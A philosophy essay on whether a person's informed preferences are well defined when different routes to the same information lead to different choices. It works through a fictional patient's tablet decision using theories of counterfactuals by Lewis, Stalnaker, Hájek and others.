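# What a Person Would Prefer After Learning More: Evaluating Counterfactuals About Preference Change

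## What is asked when we ask what someone would prefer if she knew more

An informed preference is the preference a person would have if she had some specified further information. Philosophers and economists use informed preferences to say what is good for people who have the facts wrong. Relatives and doctors use them too, though usually not by that name, when they decide for a patient who cannot decide for herself. Both uses require working out what a person would prefer under conditions that do not hold, and it is not obvious that there is always one thing she would prefer.

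A doctor offers Ana, a fictional patient, a daily tablet to help prevent an illness. She does not know its benefit, B, which is how much it lowers her chance of the illness, or its risk, R, which is how much it raises her chance of a serious side effect. She could learn both in three ways. If she read a leaflet that gave B and then R, she would decline the tablet. If she had a consultation in which the doctor explained R and then B, she would accept it. If she talked to a friend who already takes the tablet and who covered both, she would also accept it. In all three cases she would learn the same two figures, and nobody would lie to her.

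Whether Ana would prefer to take the tablet if she knew B and R depends on a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". The "if" part, called the antecedent, is here that Ana knows B and R, and it leaves out how she came to know them. The route by which the information reaches her includes its order, source, medium and timing, along with whatever else happens around it. If the antecedent specifies a route, the answer is clear from the story. For example, if she had learned B and R from the leaflet, she would have declined. But people usually leave the route out when they talk about what someone would want if she knew more, and then the answer is no longer obvious. On the standard account, the truth of the conditional depends on what Ana prefers in the possible world where she knows both facts that is most like the actual world, so we still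 have to determine which route that world contains.

### Preferences and what can change them

A preference is a comparative attitude. Ana ranks taking the tablet above not taking it, or the reverse, all things considered. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices when circumstances allow. Many economists have instead treated talk of preference as shorthand for patterns in what people choose. The mental reading suits Ana's case better. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) recall Kenneth Arrow's example of a sick person who would prefer to be well although nothing can make her well, so no choice of hers could reveal the preference. Informed preferences are even harder to observe in behaviour, because the person lacks the information and so has never chosen in light of it.

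If Ana comes to want the tablet, it will be because she prefers staying well to falling ill and believes that the tablet helps. That would be a derived preference, one based on her other preferences and her beliefs about the world. A fundamental preference is not based on any other preference, so correcting her beliefs about means cannot by itself change it. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the difference with two lottery tickets, one in each hand. You would be more or less indifferent between them until you learned that the left-hand ticket was the winner, and then you would want that one because you already wanted a winning ticket.

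Decision theory has a simple model of such changes. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Making the effort and getting in has a utility of 20 for her, making the effort and failing has a utility of −10, and not applying has a utility of 0. If she puts her chance of getting in at 40 per cent, the expected utility of applying is

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2,

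and she prefers to apply. Now suppose she learns that her chance is only 30 per cent. The sum becomes

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1,

and she prefers not to. Her utilities have stayed where they were. Only the probability has moved, past the break-even point of one in three, and her derived preference has moved with it.

Ana does not fit this model. If her utilities for health, illness and side effects are fixed, and B and R supply the probabilities, then the expected utilities are the same whether she read the leaflet or saw the doctor. Yet she would decline after one and accept after the other. Either the routes leave her with different beliefs about something else, or they change how much she cares about the outcomes, or she is not choosing by expected utility. The explanation matters because, as Greaves and Lederman note, some theorists require a person's informed preferences to agree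 with the fundamental values she actually has, while others accept new fundamental values so long as she would have them under the specified conditions. If the leaflet and the consultation would give Ana different fundamental preferences, theorists who insist on her actual values have a reason to discount at least one of the results that the other theorists lack.

Ana may also have no settled ranking now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes two kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. Some have exactly one resolution, typically because she has not yet found something out or thought it through. Others have several possible resolutions, and it is undetermined how the ranking will turn out. Ana's gap has at least two resolutions, with the same facts available in both, even though it looks like simple ignorance that more facts should remedy.

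### Why anyone consults informed preferences

We ask what someone would prefer if she knew more because her actual preferences may rest on error, as people's preferences often do, and so are not a safe guide to what is better for her. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Ahmed wants to catch the seven o'clock train and wrongly believes that he has to leave home at six. He therefore prefers leaving at six to leaving at half past, although he would like more time at home and could still catch the train if he left at half past. It would be odd to conclude that leaving at six is better for him.

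The economist John Harsanyi dealt with such cases by distinguishing the preferences a person shows in her behaviour from her true preferences, which are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. His paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the term "informed preferences" and gives a medical example. Ron has pneumonia and wants a medicine that will not work against it. If he knew the medical facts, he would want the medicine that will, so that is his informed preference. Harsanyi wanted to correct the error while keeping the person's own preferences as the final test of what is good for him. Ron wants to recover, and nobody has to overrule that wish in favour of some other idea of a good life. A drawback, which Harsanyi acknowledged, is that an informed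 preference is a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly.

The philosopher Richard Arneson proposed a similar test in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). It uses the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, thinking clearly and making no errors of reasoning. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, reports that Arneson's version from the following year uses the phrase "ideally extended deliberation". According to Voorhoeve, Arneson's reason for the test is that it stays as close as possible to a person's own view of her welfare without counting something as good for her merely because she was misinformed or reasoned badly.

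Arneson saw that full information could mean two things. Someone with a fixed taste for cheap thrills might prefer poetry if deliberation could change his tastes without effort or loss. If he took into account that his tastes would not change, he might prefer that a friend give him a jug of wine. Arneson called these first-best and second-best preferences, and measured people's opportunities by the second-best ones.

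Harsanyi's and Arneson's tests require a person to have the facts, be calm and have thought the matter through, but they don't specify how she gets there. Richard Brandt, another philosopher in this tradition, did set out a procedure for doing so. Ana could therefore pass both tests whether she read the leaflet and declined the tablet or had the consultation and accepted it.

Some philosophers doubt that mistaken preferences call for this treatment. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, considers someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard response is idealization, which counts what the person would want after a specified improvement, such as gaining full and vivid knowledge of the facts. Heathwood instead counts the desires the person actually has. Getting the pie is good in itself for him because he wants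 it so much, but eating it is bad for him on the whole because it will frustrate many of his other desires, including the desire not to feel sick. An advantage of this reply is that it doesn't rely on a guess that he would lose his appetite for the pie if he knew about the allergy.

It works for the pie because the sickness is certain and plainly outweighs the pleasure. Ana, however, has to weigh a chance of illness against a chance of a side effect. Her actual desires settle whether she would prefer to take the tablet only if they already determine how much each risk matters relative to the other. Her different responses to the same figures suggest that they may not.

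### The diamond in the box

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should aim at, begins with a very easy case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrong and asks for the empty box. A friend who knows where the diamond is would not help Fred by giving him that box, because Fred would choose the other one if he knew this one simple fact.

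Even here, Fred could learn the truth in several ways. The friend could tell him where the diamond is, or open both boxes and let him look. He would make the same choice either way, because he wants the diamond. The step is so short that people skip the conditional and say that Fred wants the other box. Ron's medicine and Ahmed's train are the same kind of case. In each, one fact corrects one choice, and the fundamental preference behind that choice doesn't change.

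Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him a much harder question: what should the code of a friendly AI look like? Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible futures of the same Fred would probably produce different AIs. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to describe cases where a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in more than one way, and "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is today.

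There can be spread with hardly any distance. Ana has spread, though she would need to learn only two facts and could follow the reasons for either decision if someone explained them to her this afternoon. Fred the programmer has plenty of both spread and distance, so his case alone can't show whether the spread comes from how thoroughly he would have changed.

### What the answer is for

People want to know what Ana would prefer for different reasons, and a disagreement between routes does different damage in each case.

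Ana may want to know what is good for her, on a theory that what is good for a person is whatever satisfies her informed preferences. Fumagalli (2025) defends such a theory in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. It is less demanding than Harsanyi's. It requires accurate information and considered judgement about the options, both of which can come in degrees, whereas an ideal theory would require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. (In Peter Railton's variant, what counts is what the informed person would want for her uninformed self.) Ana has a serious problem on any theory of this type. If the tablet is good for her because she would prefer it once informed, but some ways of becoming informed would lead her to prefer it and another would lead her to reject it, then nothing has yet made it good or bad for her.

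The same counterfactual can serve as evidence of what is good for a person. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying a person's preferences does not constitute her well-being, however informed and rational they are. Her preferences may still indicate it, because people who are trying to benefit themselves, and who are good judges of what benefits them, will tend to prefer what is good for them. Ana's preferences after the leaflet and after the consultation are then conflicting evidence. One of them may be mistaken about what is good for her, and other evidence might show which. Fumagalli objects that it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without relying on some theory of what welfare is. The objection applies here, since judging which of Ana's preferences is better evidence of her welfare requires some idea of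 what welfare is.

Someone who has to decide for Ana when she cannot decide for herself may also need the counterfactual as a guide. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, examines the rule that a relative or doctor should make the decision an incompetent patient would have made if competent. The rule goes back to nineteenth-century cases in which relatives asked for a share of the surplus income of a person who had lost his reason, and courts considered whether he would have given it to them if he had been of sound mind. Broström points out that "if competent" leaves open how competent the patient should be, what beliefs, values and mood she should have, and in what circumstances she should decide. *What the patient would have decided*, which Broström wrote with two colleagues, concludes that the rule as usually worded gives little or no guidance. If Ana's brother had to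 decide for her, he would have to imagine her learning about the tablet in some way, and the rule would give him no reason to imagine her learning from the doctor rather than the leaflet.

Whichever use someone has in mind, what Ana would prefer is a separate question from why her preference should count. Hausman and Fumagalli are arguing about why it should count, and so is Broström, who doubts that the usual reasons for respecting a patient's choices apply to choices she never made. A patient who decides for herself exercises her freedom and is responsible for the result, and neither is true when someone else imagines her decision. Broström suggests that the point of imagining it is to show her respect, so a careful judgment does not harm her just by being wrong. Even on that view, the person deciding has to try to get her preference right, so there has to be a correct answer about what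 she would prefer.

Everybody knows which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, so the discussion can go straight to whether his friend should act on that choice. In Ana's case, we have to find out whether she has an informed preference about the tablet before we can ask why it should count. A person could be convinced that informed preferences determine what is good for people and still have no idea what to tell her.

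## How theories of counterfactuals assign an answer

One natural reply to the puzzle about Ana is to defer to the philosophers and linguists who have studied counterfactuals for decades. The best theory of counterfactuals, whichever it turns out to be, should apply to "if Ana knew B and R, she would decline" as it does to any other counterfactual. A theorist of well-being could then use the resulting answer without developing her own theory of counterfactuals.

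It is noon, and Ana still knows neither figure. The leaflet is unopened in her kitchen and takes two minutes to read. Her doctor offers twenty-minute phone consultations. Her friend lives next door, likes to talk, and would need half an hour. Suppose for now that these are the only ways she could learn the figures, and that she would certainly decline after reading the leaflet and certainly accept after either conversation.

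That Ana knows B and R does not logically entail that she declines, so we have to combine the antecedent with other facts, and it is hard to say which. Dohrn (2020), *Counterfactual Conditionals*, traces this difficulty to a 1947 paper by Nelson Goodman. We can't hold fixed everything that is actually true, because Ana doesn't actually know the figures. Leaving out only that fact is not enough. In Goodman's example, Jones is in neither of the Carolinas. If we hold fixed that he is not in South Carolina, it follows that if he were in Carolina, he would be in North Carolina, but if we hold fixed that he is not in North Carolina, it follows that he would be in South Carolina. Likewise, if we hold fixed that Ana talks to nobody, she must have read the leaflet, and so she declines, but if we hold fixed that the leaflet stays shut, she must have talked to someone, and so she accepts. Goodman proposed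 holding fixed only the facts that would still obtain if the antecedent were true. But identifying those facts requires another counterfactual, and he admitted that he saw no way out of the circle.

### The most similar world

Robert Stalnaker's theory of 1968 starts from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the antecedent to their beliefs, adjust the rest to keep everything consistent, and check whether the consequent is then true. Stalnaker turned this procedure for beliefs into a rule about possible worlds. We take a world where the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one, and we look at whether the consequent is true there. More formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a single world f(A, w), and

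"if A were the case, C would be the case" is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w).

"If Ana knew B and R, she would decline" is true if the selection function f selects a world where she reads the leaflet, and false if it selects one where she talks to the doctor or the friend. A conditional with an impossible antecedent A counts as true whatever its consequent C is.

Stalnaker requires f to select a world where the antecedent is true, and to select w itself if the antecedent is already true at w. The selections for different antecedents must also fit together into one ordering of worlds. A function that selects the leaflet world and one that selects the consultation world can both meet these conditions.

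The conditions do give us a logic. On Stalnaker's theory, as Hájek explains in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, adding to the antecedent of a true conditional can make it false. Even if Ana would decline if she knew B and R, it doesn't follow that she would decline if she knew them and had heard them from her doctor, since the longer antecedent may take us to a different world. This result is welcome, because otherwise a true conditional about Ana in general would contradict what we know about each route. We may, however, join the consequents of conditionals with the same antecedent. If Ana would decline if she knew the figures, and would feel relieved if she knew them, then she would decline and feel relieved if she knew them. Hájek calls this inference agglomeration.

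David Lewis proposed a similar theory in 1973, in a book that opens with the claim that kangaroos without tails would topple over. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, quotes his first gloss on it: they topple over in any tailless state of affairs that resembles the actual one as closely as their having no tails permits. Lewis's official rule compares worlds and doesn't require a single closest one:

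The counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true exactly when some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

David Lewis thought that sometimes there is no closest world where the antecedent is true. For example, if he were over seven feet tall, there would be no closest height he could have. Seven feet and half an inch is closer to his actual height than seven feet and an inch, seven feet and a third of an inch is closer still, and so on without end.

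On Lewis's rule, Ana would decline if some world where she learns the figures from the leaflet is closer than every world where she learns them by talking to someone. She would accept if some world where the doctor or the friend tells her is closer than every leaflet world. It doesn't matter whether the doctor worlds or the friend worlds are closer, because she accepts in both. The two rules thus agree about Ana whenever one route is clearly closest, though someone still has to judge which route that is.

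### What makes one world closer than another

At first Stalnaker and Lewis relied on an ordinary sense of resemblance. In 1975 Kit Fine pointed out that this counts the wrong counterfactuals as true. Suppose it is true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. No holocaust has happened, so a world where he presses the button and the mechanism fails resembles ours far more than a world where the missiles launch. Judging by resemblance, we would wrongly conclude that pressing the button would not have caused a holocaust.

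Ana's case would go wrong in the same way. She isn't taking the tablet now, so a world where she learns the figures and declines will be more like the actual world, over the following years, than a world where she takes one every morning. Judging by ordinary resemblance, we would therefore conclude that she would decline, for a reason that has nothing to do with her, and we would conclude the same about anything else people are not already doing.

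Lewis answered Fine in 1979 with a ranking of what matters to closeness, which he gave in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979). In order of importance, we should

1. avoid big, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature;
2. make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of law;
4. give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

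The ranking permits a small miracle. Lewis assumed, for the sake of argument, that the laws are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or at none. In a world where Ana opened the leaflet this morning and no law was violated, the entire past would therefore be different. Lewis's ranking counts a world as closer if its past matches ours until a few of her neurons fire contrary to law, moving her hand to the leaflet, and everything then follows the laws again. The ranking also gives the right result in Nixon's case. A second small miracle could stop the missiles, but pressing the button would still leave traces everywhere, and removing them all would take a big miracle. Stopping the missiles alone would gain only approximate similarity, which counts for little or nothing.

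This treatment of the past helps with informed preferences because the Ana who knows B and R has the same childhood, illnesses and values as the actual Ana until something starts to inform her. We don't have to wonder whether she would have become a more cautious person at twelve. However, *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis fails to give the result that later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse.

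The second item in the ranking causes trouble when an antecedent could come true at different times. Hájek takes an example from John Pollock, in which someone left a coat in a bar. One potential thief passed at ten o'clock and another at midnight, and neither took it. A midnight theft preserves two more hours of perfect match, so Lewis's ranking implies that if someone had stolen the coat, they would have done so at midnight. Hájek adds that, by the same reasoning, if he had clicked his fingers at some time last year, he would have done it at the last stroke of New Year's Eve, and the same holds for everyone else who didn't click their fingers last year.

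In Ana's case, she has to know both figures by noon. The leaflet world can match the actual world until 11:58, the consultation world until 11:40, and the world where her friend tells her until 11:30. The leaflet world is closest because leaflets are quick to read, so "if Ana knew B and R, she would decline" is true. If her friend had been willing to tell her both figures in a few seconds, and Ana had reacted as she does to the longer conversation, "she would accept" would have been true instead. A theory of well-being that adopted this answer would make whether the tablet is good or bad for Ana depend on how quickly she could be told the figures. There may be an even later departure, in which a miracle puts the two figures into her memory a moment before noon. A belief formed that way might not be knowledge, but the ranking itself does not exclude it.

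Lewis did not always insist on the largest possible match. As Hájek notes, elsewhere in the same paper Lewis asks only for "a lot of" it. He also discusses a simpler analysis, which he thought worked well enough for ordinary suppositions about a particular time, though not for tailless kangaroos. On this analysis, the past stays exactly as it was until a short transition period before the antecedent comes true. The transition prevents absurd jumps. Suppose a match was a foot from the striking surface until a certain moment. Without a transition, if someone had struck it at that moment, it would have had to travel the foot in no time. "There may be a variety of ways the transition might go," Lewis writes, and he hoped that no true counterfactual would single one out in detail, since that would look too much like the present causing the past. Ana learns the figures during such a transition.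 The simpler analysis avoids the silly result about reading speed because it leaves open how the transition goes.

A relative might try to choose by reasoning backwards: Ana never reads leaflets, so if she knew the figures, she would have to have phoned the doctor. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument and borrows an example from Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. If he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis accepts that this reasoning can be right in a special context, but says it is not the standard way to interpret counterfactuals. The relative therefore needs a reason to depart from the standard interpretation, even though Ana's habits are better evidence about her than the length of a leaflet.

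### Computing the answer from a causal model

Another family of theories, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, uses structural equations rather than similarity between worlds. Each equation states how one variable in a system depends on its causes. To evaluate a counterfactual, we first fix the background facts as they actually are. Then we intervene on the variable in the antecedent by deleting the equation that normally determines it and setting the variable to the value the antecedent specifies, while leaving its causes unchanged. Finally, we use the remaining equations to compute the effects.

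A model of Ana needs only a few variables. Let M be the method by which she learns, with the possible values *none*, *leaflet*, *doctor* and *friend*. Let K be 1 if she knows both figures and 0 if she doesn't, and let D be her decision. The equations are

K = 1 if M is *leaflet*, *doctor* or *friend*, and K = 0 if M is *none*;

D is *decline* if K = 1 and M is *leaflet*, *accept* if K = 1 and M is *doctor* or *friend*, and *undecided* if K = 0.

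In fact M is *none*. To find out what Ana would do if she knew the figures, we delete the equation for K and set K to 1. M is a cause of K, so it stays at *none*. But the equation for D has no entry for someone who knows the figures though nothing informed her. We could add one, but it would describe Ana in a situation that nobody could ever observe.

We could also intervene on M. If we set it to *leaflet*, K becomes 1 and D becomes *decline*, and if we set it to *doctor*, D becomes *accept*. These answers are definite, but they are about the leaflet and the doctor, and we could already answer those questions. A modeller could leave M out and let D depend on K alone. The model would then return the single answer that the modeller wrote into the equation for D. This would do no harm in the case of Fred and his diamond, since he picks the same box however he learns where the diamond is.

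An intervention resembles Lewis's small miracle because both change the antecedent without changing what came before it. A causal model has the advantage of making every assumption explicit. In Ana's case, we can see that her knowledge has no effect on her decision that is separate from how she got it.

### Ties between worlds

Perhaps no fact makes one of Ana's routes closer than another. In Lewis's example of such a tie, the question is whether Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. As *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* puts the intuition, there seems to be no good reason to think either world is closer. Suppose we drop the rule about late departures, and the leaflet and the consultation tie in the same way.

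On Lewis's rule, it is then false that Ana would decline if she knew the figures, and also false that she would accept, because no world where she does one is closer than every world where she does the other. Lewis thus rejects conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be true if A were true, or C would be false if A were true. In Ana's case, the principle implies that either she would decline if she knew the figures, or she would not decline if she knew them.

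Stalnaker accepts the principle, and his original rule guarantees it, since she either declines or doesn't at any one selected world. Ties are awkward for this rule because it has to select one world and there are two equally good candidates. In a 1981 defence of the principle, he dealt with ties by supervaluation, a method developed for vague language and sentences about things that do not exist. Swanson's *Ordering Supervaluationism, Counterpart Theory, and Ersatz Fundamentality* defines a sentence as supertrue if it is true on every admissible interpretation. Here, the admissible interpretations are the permissible ways of selecting a world. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

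The two theories then treat Ana's tie as follows.

| If Ana knew B and R ... | Lewis | Stalnaker with supervaluation |
|---|---|---|
| she would decline | false | indeterminate |
| she would accept | false | indeterminate |
| she would decline, or else she would accept (two conditionals joined by "or") | false | true |
| she would make one decision or the other (one conditional) | true | true |

On Stalnaker's treatment, the sentence in the third row is true because one of its halves holds whichever world we select. Neither half is true by itself, because which one holds depends on the world selected.

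Ordinary speech seems to favour Stalnaker's theory. *Talking about worlds* points out that even Lewis admitted it is odd to deny both that Bizet would be Italian if he and Verdi were compatriots and that he would not be. The double denial sounds like a contradiction, but it is true on Lewis's theory. *Illusions of Commutativity*, by Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, discusses related evidence that "not: if A, would C" seems to mean the same as "if A, would not C". When Ana's brother denies that she would accept the tablet if she knew the figures, we take him to mean that she would turn it down, not that there might be a tie. I doubt theory can rest much on this, since we also hear "I don't think it will rain" as a prediction of dry weather, although someone with no opinion about the weather could say it truly.

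The word "might" poses a problem for Stalnaker's theory. Plausibly, if Ana might decline if she knew, then it is false that she would not decline. By conditional excluded middle, it follows that she would decline. So "she might decline" implies "she would decline", and "she might accept" likewise implies "she would accept". As *Talking about worlds* observes, this can't be right, because a coin that might have landed heads need not be one that would have. Lewis avoids the result by giving up conditional excluded middle. Stalnaker accepts that principle, so he has to weaken the link between "might" and "would" that Lewis keeps.

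Suppose a theorist holds that the tablet is good for Ana if and only if she would prefer it once informed. On Lewis's rule, neither the tablet nor declining it is good for her by this test, and there is nothing more to find out. On Stalnaker's, it is indeterminate whether the tablet is good for her, and how anyone should act on an indeterminate answer is a further problem. Neither theory supports the idea that there must be one thing she would prefer, which a clever enough investigator could discover. Someone who accepts conditional excluded middle may say that she either would or would not prefer the tablet, but when there is a tie, this is no more informative than saying that a borderline bald man is either bald or not.

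### If her response is a matter of chance

So far Ana's response to each route has been certain. Real people are less predictable, so suppose that if she read the leaflet, there would be a 99 per cent chance that she declined and a 1 per cent chance that she accepted. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that counterfactuals like "If Ana read the leaflet, she would decline" are false, even though this one seems safe to assert.

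Hájek begins with a fair coin that nobody ever tosses. In a story he borrows from Stalnaker, Tweedledee is convinced that the coin would have landed heads, and Tweedledum that it would have landed tails. If someone had tossed the coin and run off with it, one of them would be right. Since there was no toss, nothing in the world could make either of them right, and Stalnaker concludes that neither is. Hájek goes further and says that both are wrong, because to insist on an outcome is to deny that the toss was chancy. He thinks this holds however lopsided the chances are.

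To see why a high chance doesn't help, suppose that it did, and that 99 per cent was high enough to make a "would" claim true. Imagine a thousand patients like Ana, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of declining after reading the leaflet. If they all read it, the first would decline, the second would decline, and so on, and by agglomeration they would all decline. But the chance that they all decline is

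0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. The chance that at least one of them accepts is therefore well over 99 per cent, and so by the same rule at least one of them would accept. We have contradicted ourselves. A higher threshold only means that we need more patients. Hájek's own version uses a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails and 100 million tosses. He concludes that nothing short of certainty will do, and since he thinks that quantum mechanics leaves a tiny chance of almost anything, most of the counterfactuals that people utter are false.

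If Hájek is right, it is false that Fred would choose the other box if he knew where the diamond was, and claims about informed preferences face this problem in easy cases as well as hard ones. But Hájek holds that a false counterfactual can still be perfectly good to assert, and may be approximately true if the chance of its consequent is close to 1, much as we can say that France is hexagonal. On this view, the claim about Fred is fine for practical purposes, but "Ana would decline if she knew B and R" isn't even close to true if she might just as well have talked to her doctor.

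Others try to keep ordinary counterfactuals true. Hannes Leitgeb's theory, as Hájek describes it, requires only a very high chance, and context determines how high. Anyone who takes this approach must restrict agglomeration or let the threshold change when we go from one patient to a thousand. I find that acceptable for claims about what a patient would do, since we rarely need to combine a thousand of them. But this approach doesn't help with Ana, whose chances may be nowhere near any sensible threshold.

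Stefánsson (2017) goes further in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, postulating primitive modal facts, or "counterfacts", that make "would" claims true even about chancy processes. There would then be a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, though nobody could observe it. Hájek replies in *Contra counterfactism*, and in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* he objects that such facts have no basis in anything else and that the theory needs an enormous number of them. Counterfacts also seem a poor basis for using informed preferences to judge what is good for someone. Suppose there were a counterfact that Ana would decline, but nothing in her values, habits or circumstances accounted for it. It is hard to see why that fact should help determine what is good for her.

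The remaining option is to retreat from "would" to "would probably". Hájek offers a rule for this:

"if A were the case, C would be the case with probability p" is true if and only if ch(C | A) = p,

where ch(C | A) is the chance of C given A at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A, when things could still have gone either way. On his theory plain "would" is the special case in which p is 1. The rule has the advantage that it can use every route. Suppose that, given that Ana comes to know both figures by noon, there is a 50 per cent chance that she got them from the leaflet, a 30 per cent chance that she got them from the doctor and a 20 per cent chance that she got them from her friend. If her responses are again certain, the chance that she declines is

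0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5.

If the doctor's phone line breaks down and the friend goes on holiday, the leaflet's share rises to 90 per cent, and Ana would probably decline, although nothing about her has changed. A pharmacist deciding how many tablets to order should use the resulting estimate, which weights each route by how likely it is. But a likely route may be a poor way to become informed. If most people in Ana's town who learn B and R learn them from a man who shouts at them in the street, the estimate will mostly reflect how she would respond to him.

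### Defining counterfactuals by their role in preference

All of these theories explain counterfactuals without appealing to preferences. The philosopher Andrew Bacon has instead proposed defining counterfactuals by their role in rational preference. This could be a problem for a theorist who explains informed preferences by counterfactuals, since she may end up explaining preference in terms of preference.

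Suppose Ana's brother wants her to decline and cares about nothing else in the matter. How much he should want someone to inform her depends on how confident he is that she would decline if informed. If he were sure of it, he should want her to know the figures as much as he wants her to decline. We could try to define the proposition that she would decline if she knew as whatever proposition a rational person's preferences depend on in this way.

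Whether the account is circular depends on whose preferences it uses to define counterfactuals. The brother already has a preference about informing Ana, whereas she would have the preference about the tablet only if she knew more. The account need not be circular, because we can describe what is rational for him without first settling what she would prefer, just as we can describe how a rational person bets on a horse without knowing which horse will win. Someone who explains Ana's informed preferences by counterfactuals, and counterfactuals by the structure of rational preference, is using "preference" first for what Ana in particular would want and then for how any rational person's preferences are structured.

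Her account does become circular if she then explains rational preference as Harsanyi explained true preference, by what a person would prefer under ideal conditions. That explanation contains a counterfactual, which itself needs an account of rational preference. To avoid the circle, she has to describe rational preference by conditions that don't mention what anyone would prefer, such as consistency. She also can't treat an actual preference as only a pattern in what someone would choose in various circumstances, because that would reintroduce counterfactuals. Avoiding the circle is at least possible on the mental reading, on which preferences are states that cause choices.

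Keeping counterfactuals out of what people's preferences are about is a separate matter, and probably impossible. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) describe two patients with equal claims to a single kidney. One gets it and the other dies. Most people think this outcome is less bad if a fair lottery decided who got the kidney, because the patient who died at least had a chance. They care about what could have happened as well as what did. Similarly, falling ill may seem worse to Ana if she could have prevented it with a tablet. This is no more circular than wanting a fair lottery, because a preference can be about a counterfactual without a counterfactual being what makes it a preference.

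So Bacon's proposal needn't undermine the use of counterfactuals to explain informed preferences, but it doesn't settle Ana's case either. Her brother should be keen for her to read the leaflet and keen for her not to phone the doctor. How he should feel about her simply knowing the figures depends on how he thinks she would learn them.

### What the best theory needs from us

A theorist of well-being who defers to the best theory of counterfactuals gets a logic, so she won't argue from what Ana would prefer if she knew B and R to what Ana would prefer if she had heard them from her doctor. She also gets a decision on whether ties make "would" claims false or indeterminate, and a reason to keep Ana's past as it was. But she still has to supply a standard of closeness (or a causal model, or a set of chances) and an antecedent with enough content to apply it to.

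A defender of these theories might say that this is no defect. The rule for "and" is that "P and Q" is true when P is true and Q is true, and nobody complains that we can't use it to find out which conjunctions are true. Hájek replies that we already understand what it is for P and for Q to be true, but have no independent grasp of an ordering of worlds that nobody has specified. I think both points are fair. An unspecified ordering may be enough for someone studying how conditionals work in English, but it is useless to Ana's brother because the ordering is the part he needed help with.

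Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague and that people settle the vagueness differently in different conversations, so no single ordering is correct for all purposes. He thought it right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War, and also right to say that he would have used catapults, though not to say both together. Similarly, Ana's doctor, thinking of the consultation she would give, may say that Ana would take the tablet if she knew the figures, while the pharmacist, thinking of the leaflet in the packet, may say that she would not. On Lewis's view, each can be right in their own conversation. That is a sensible way to understand two people chatting about Ana, but it becomes a problem once what is good for her depends on the answer, since whether the tablet is good for her can't change between the surgery and the pharmacy.

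## What "if she knew more" leaves open

Ana knows B and R at noon if she has the two figures in her head by then, however they got there.

Naming two facts is already more precise than people usually are. If Ana's brother asks only what she would want "if she knew more", he has to decide which facts to add. They might include what it is like to take a tablet every morning for twenty years, or how many people give up after a month. He also has to decide the order in which she learns them and the source. The medium matters too, because she can reread a page, while on the phone she can interrupt the speaker. Finally, he has to decide how quickly she learns the facts and how long before noon, since she may feel differently after a night's sleep.

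Other things in her life also have to change. If she talked to her doctor this morning, she missed whatever else she would have been doing, and she knows that her doctor thought the tablet was worth discussing for twenty minutes. She can't hear the figures from the doctor without learning who told her, so the three routes never leave her with exactly the same information, even though they give her the same two figures. Adding everything she would learn by any of them wouldn't remove this problem, because an Ana who remembers the leaflet, the consultation and the chat with her friend has taken a fourth route, in which those events happened in a particular order.

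### The leaflet on the table

A closeness rule fills these gaps with whatever departs least from the actual world. If we ignore Lewis's preference for late departures, we only need to find the smallest change. The leaflet is on Ana's kitchen table, so she only has to unfold it. For the consultation, she has to phone and a busy doctor has to be free. Her friend has to be at home with half an hour to spare. The leaflet world is closest, so "she would decline" is true. If what is good for Ana is whatever she would prefer once informed, the tablet is not good for her.

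Now suppose her brother threw the leaflet in the recycling. She would have to dig it out to read it, so one of the conversations is now closest, and she accepts after either of them. The tablet has become good for her, although her health, her values and the tablet have not changed. By this reasoning, a manufacturer could make its tablets good for people like Ana by leaving the leaflet out of the packet.

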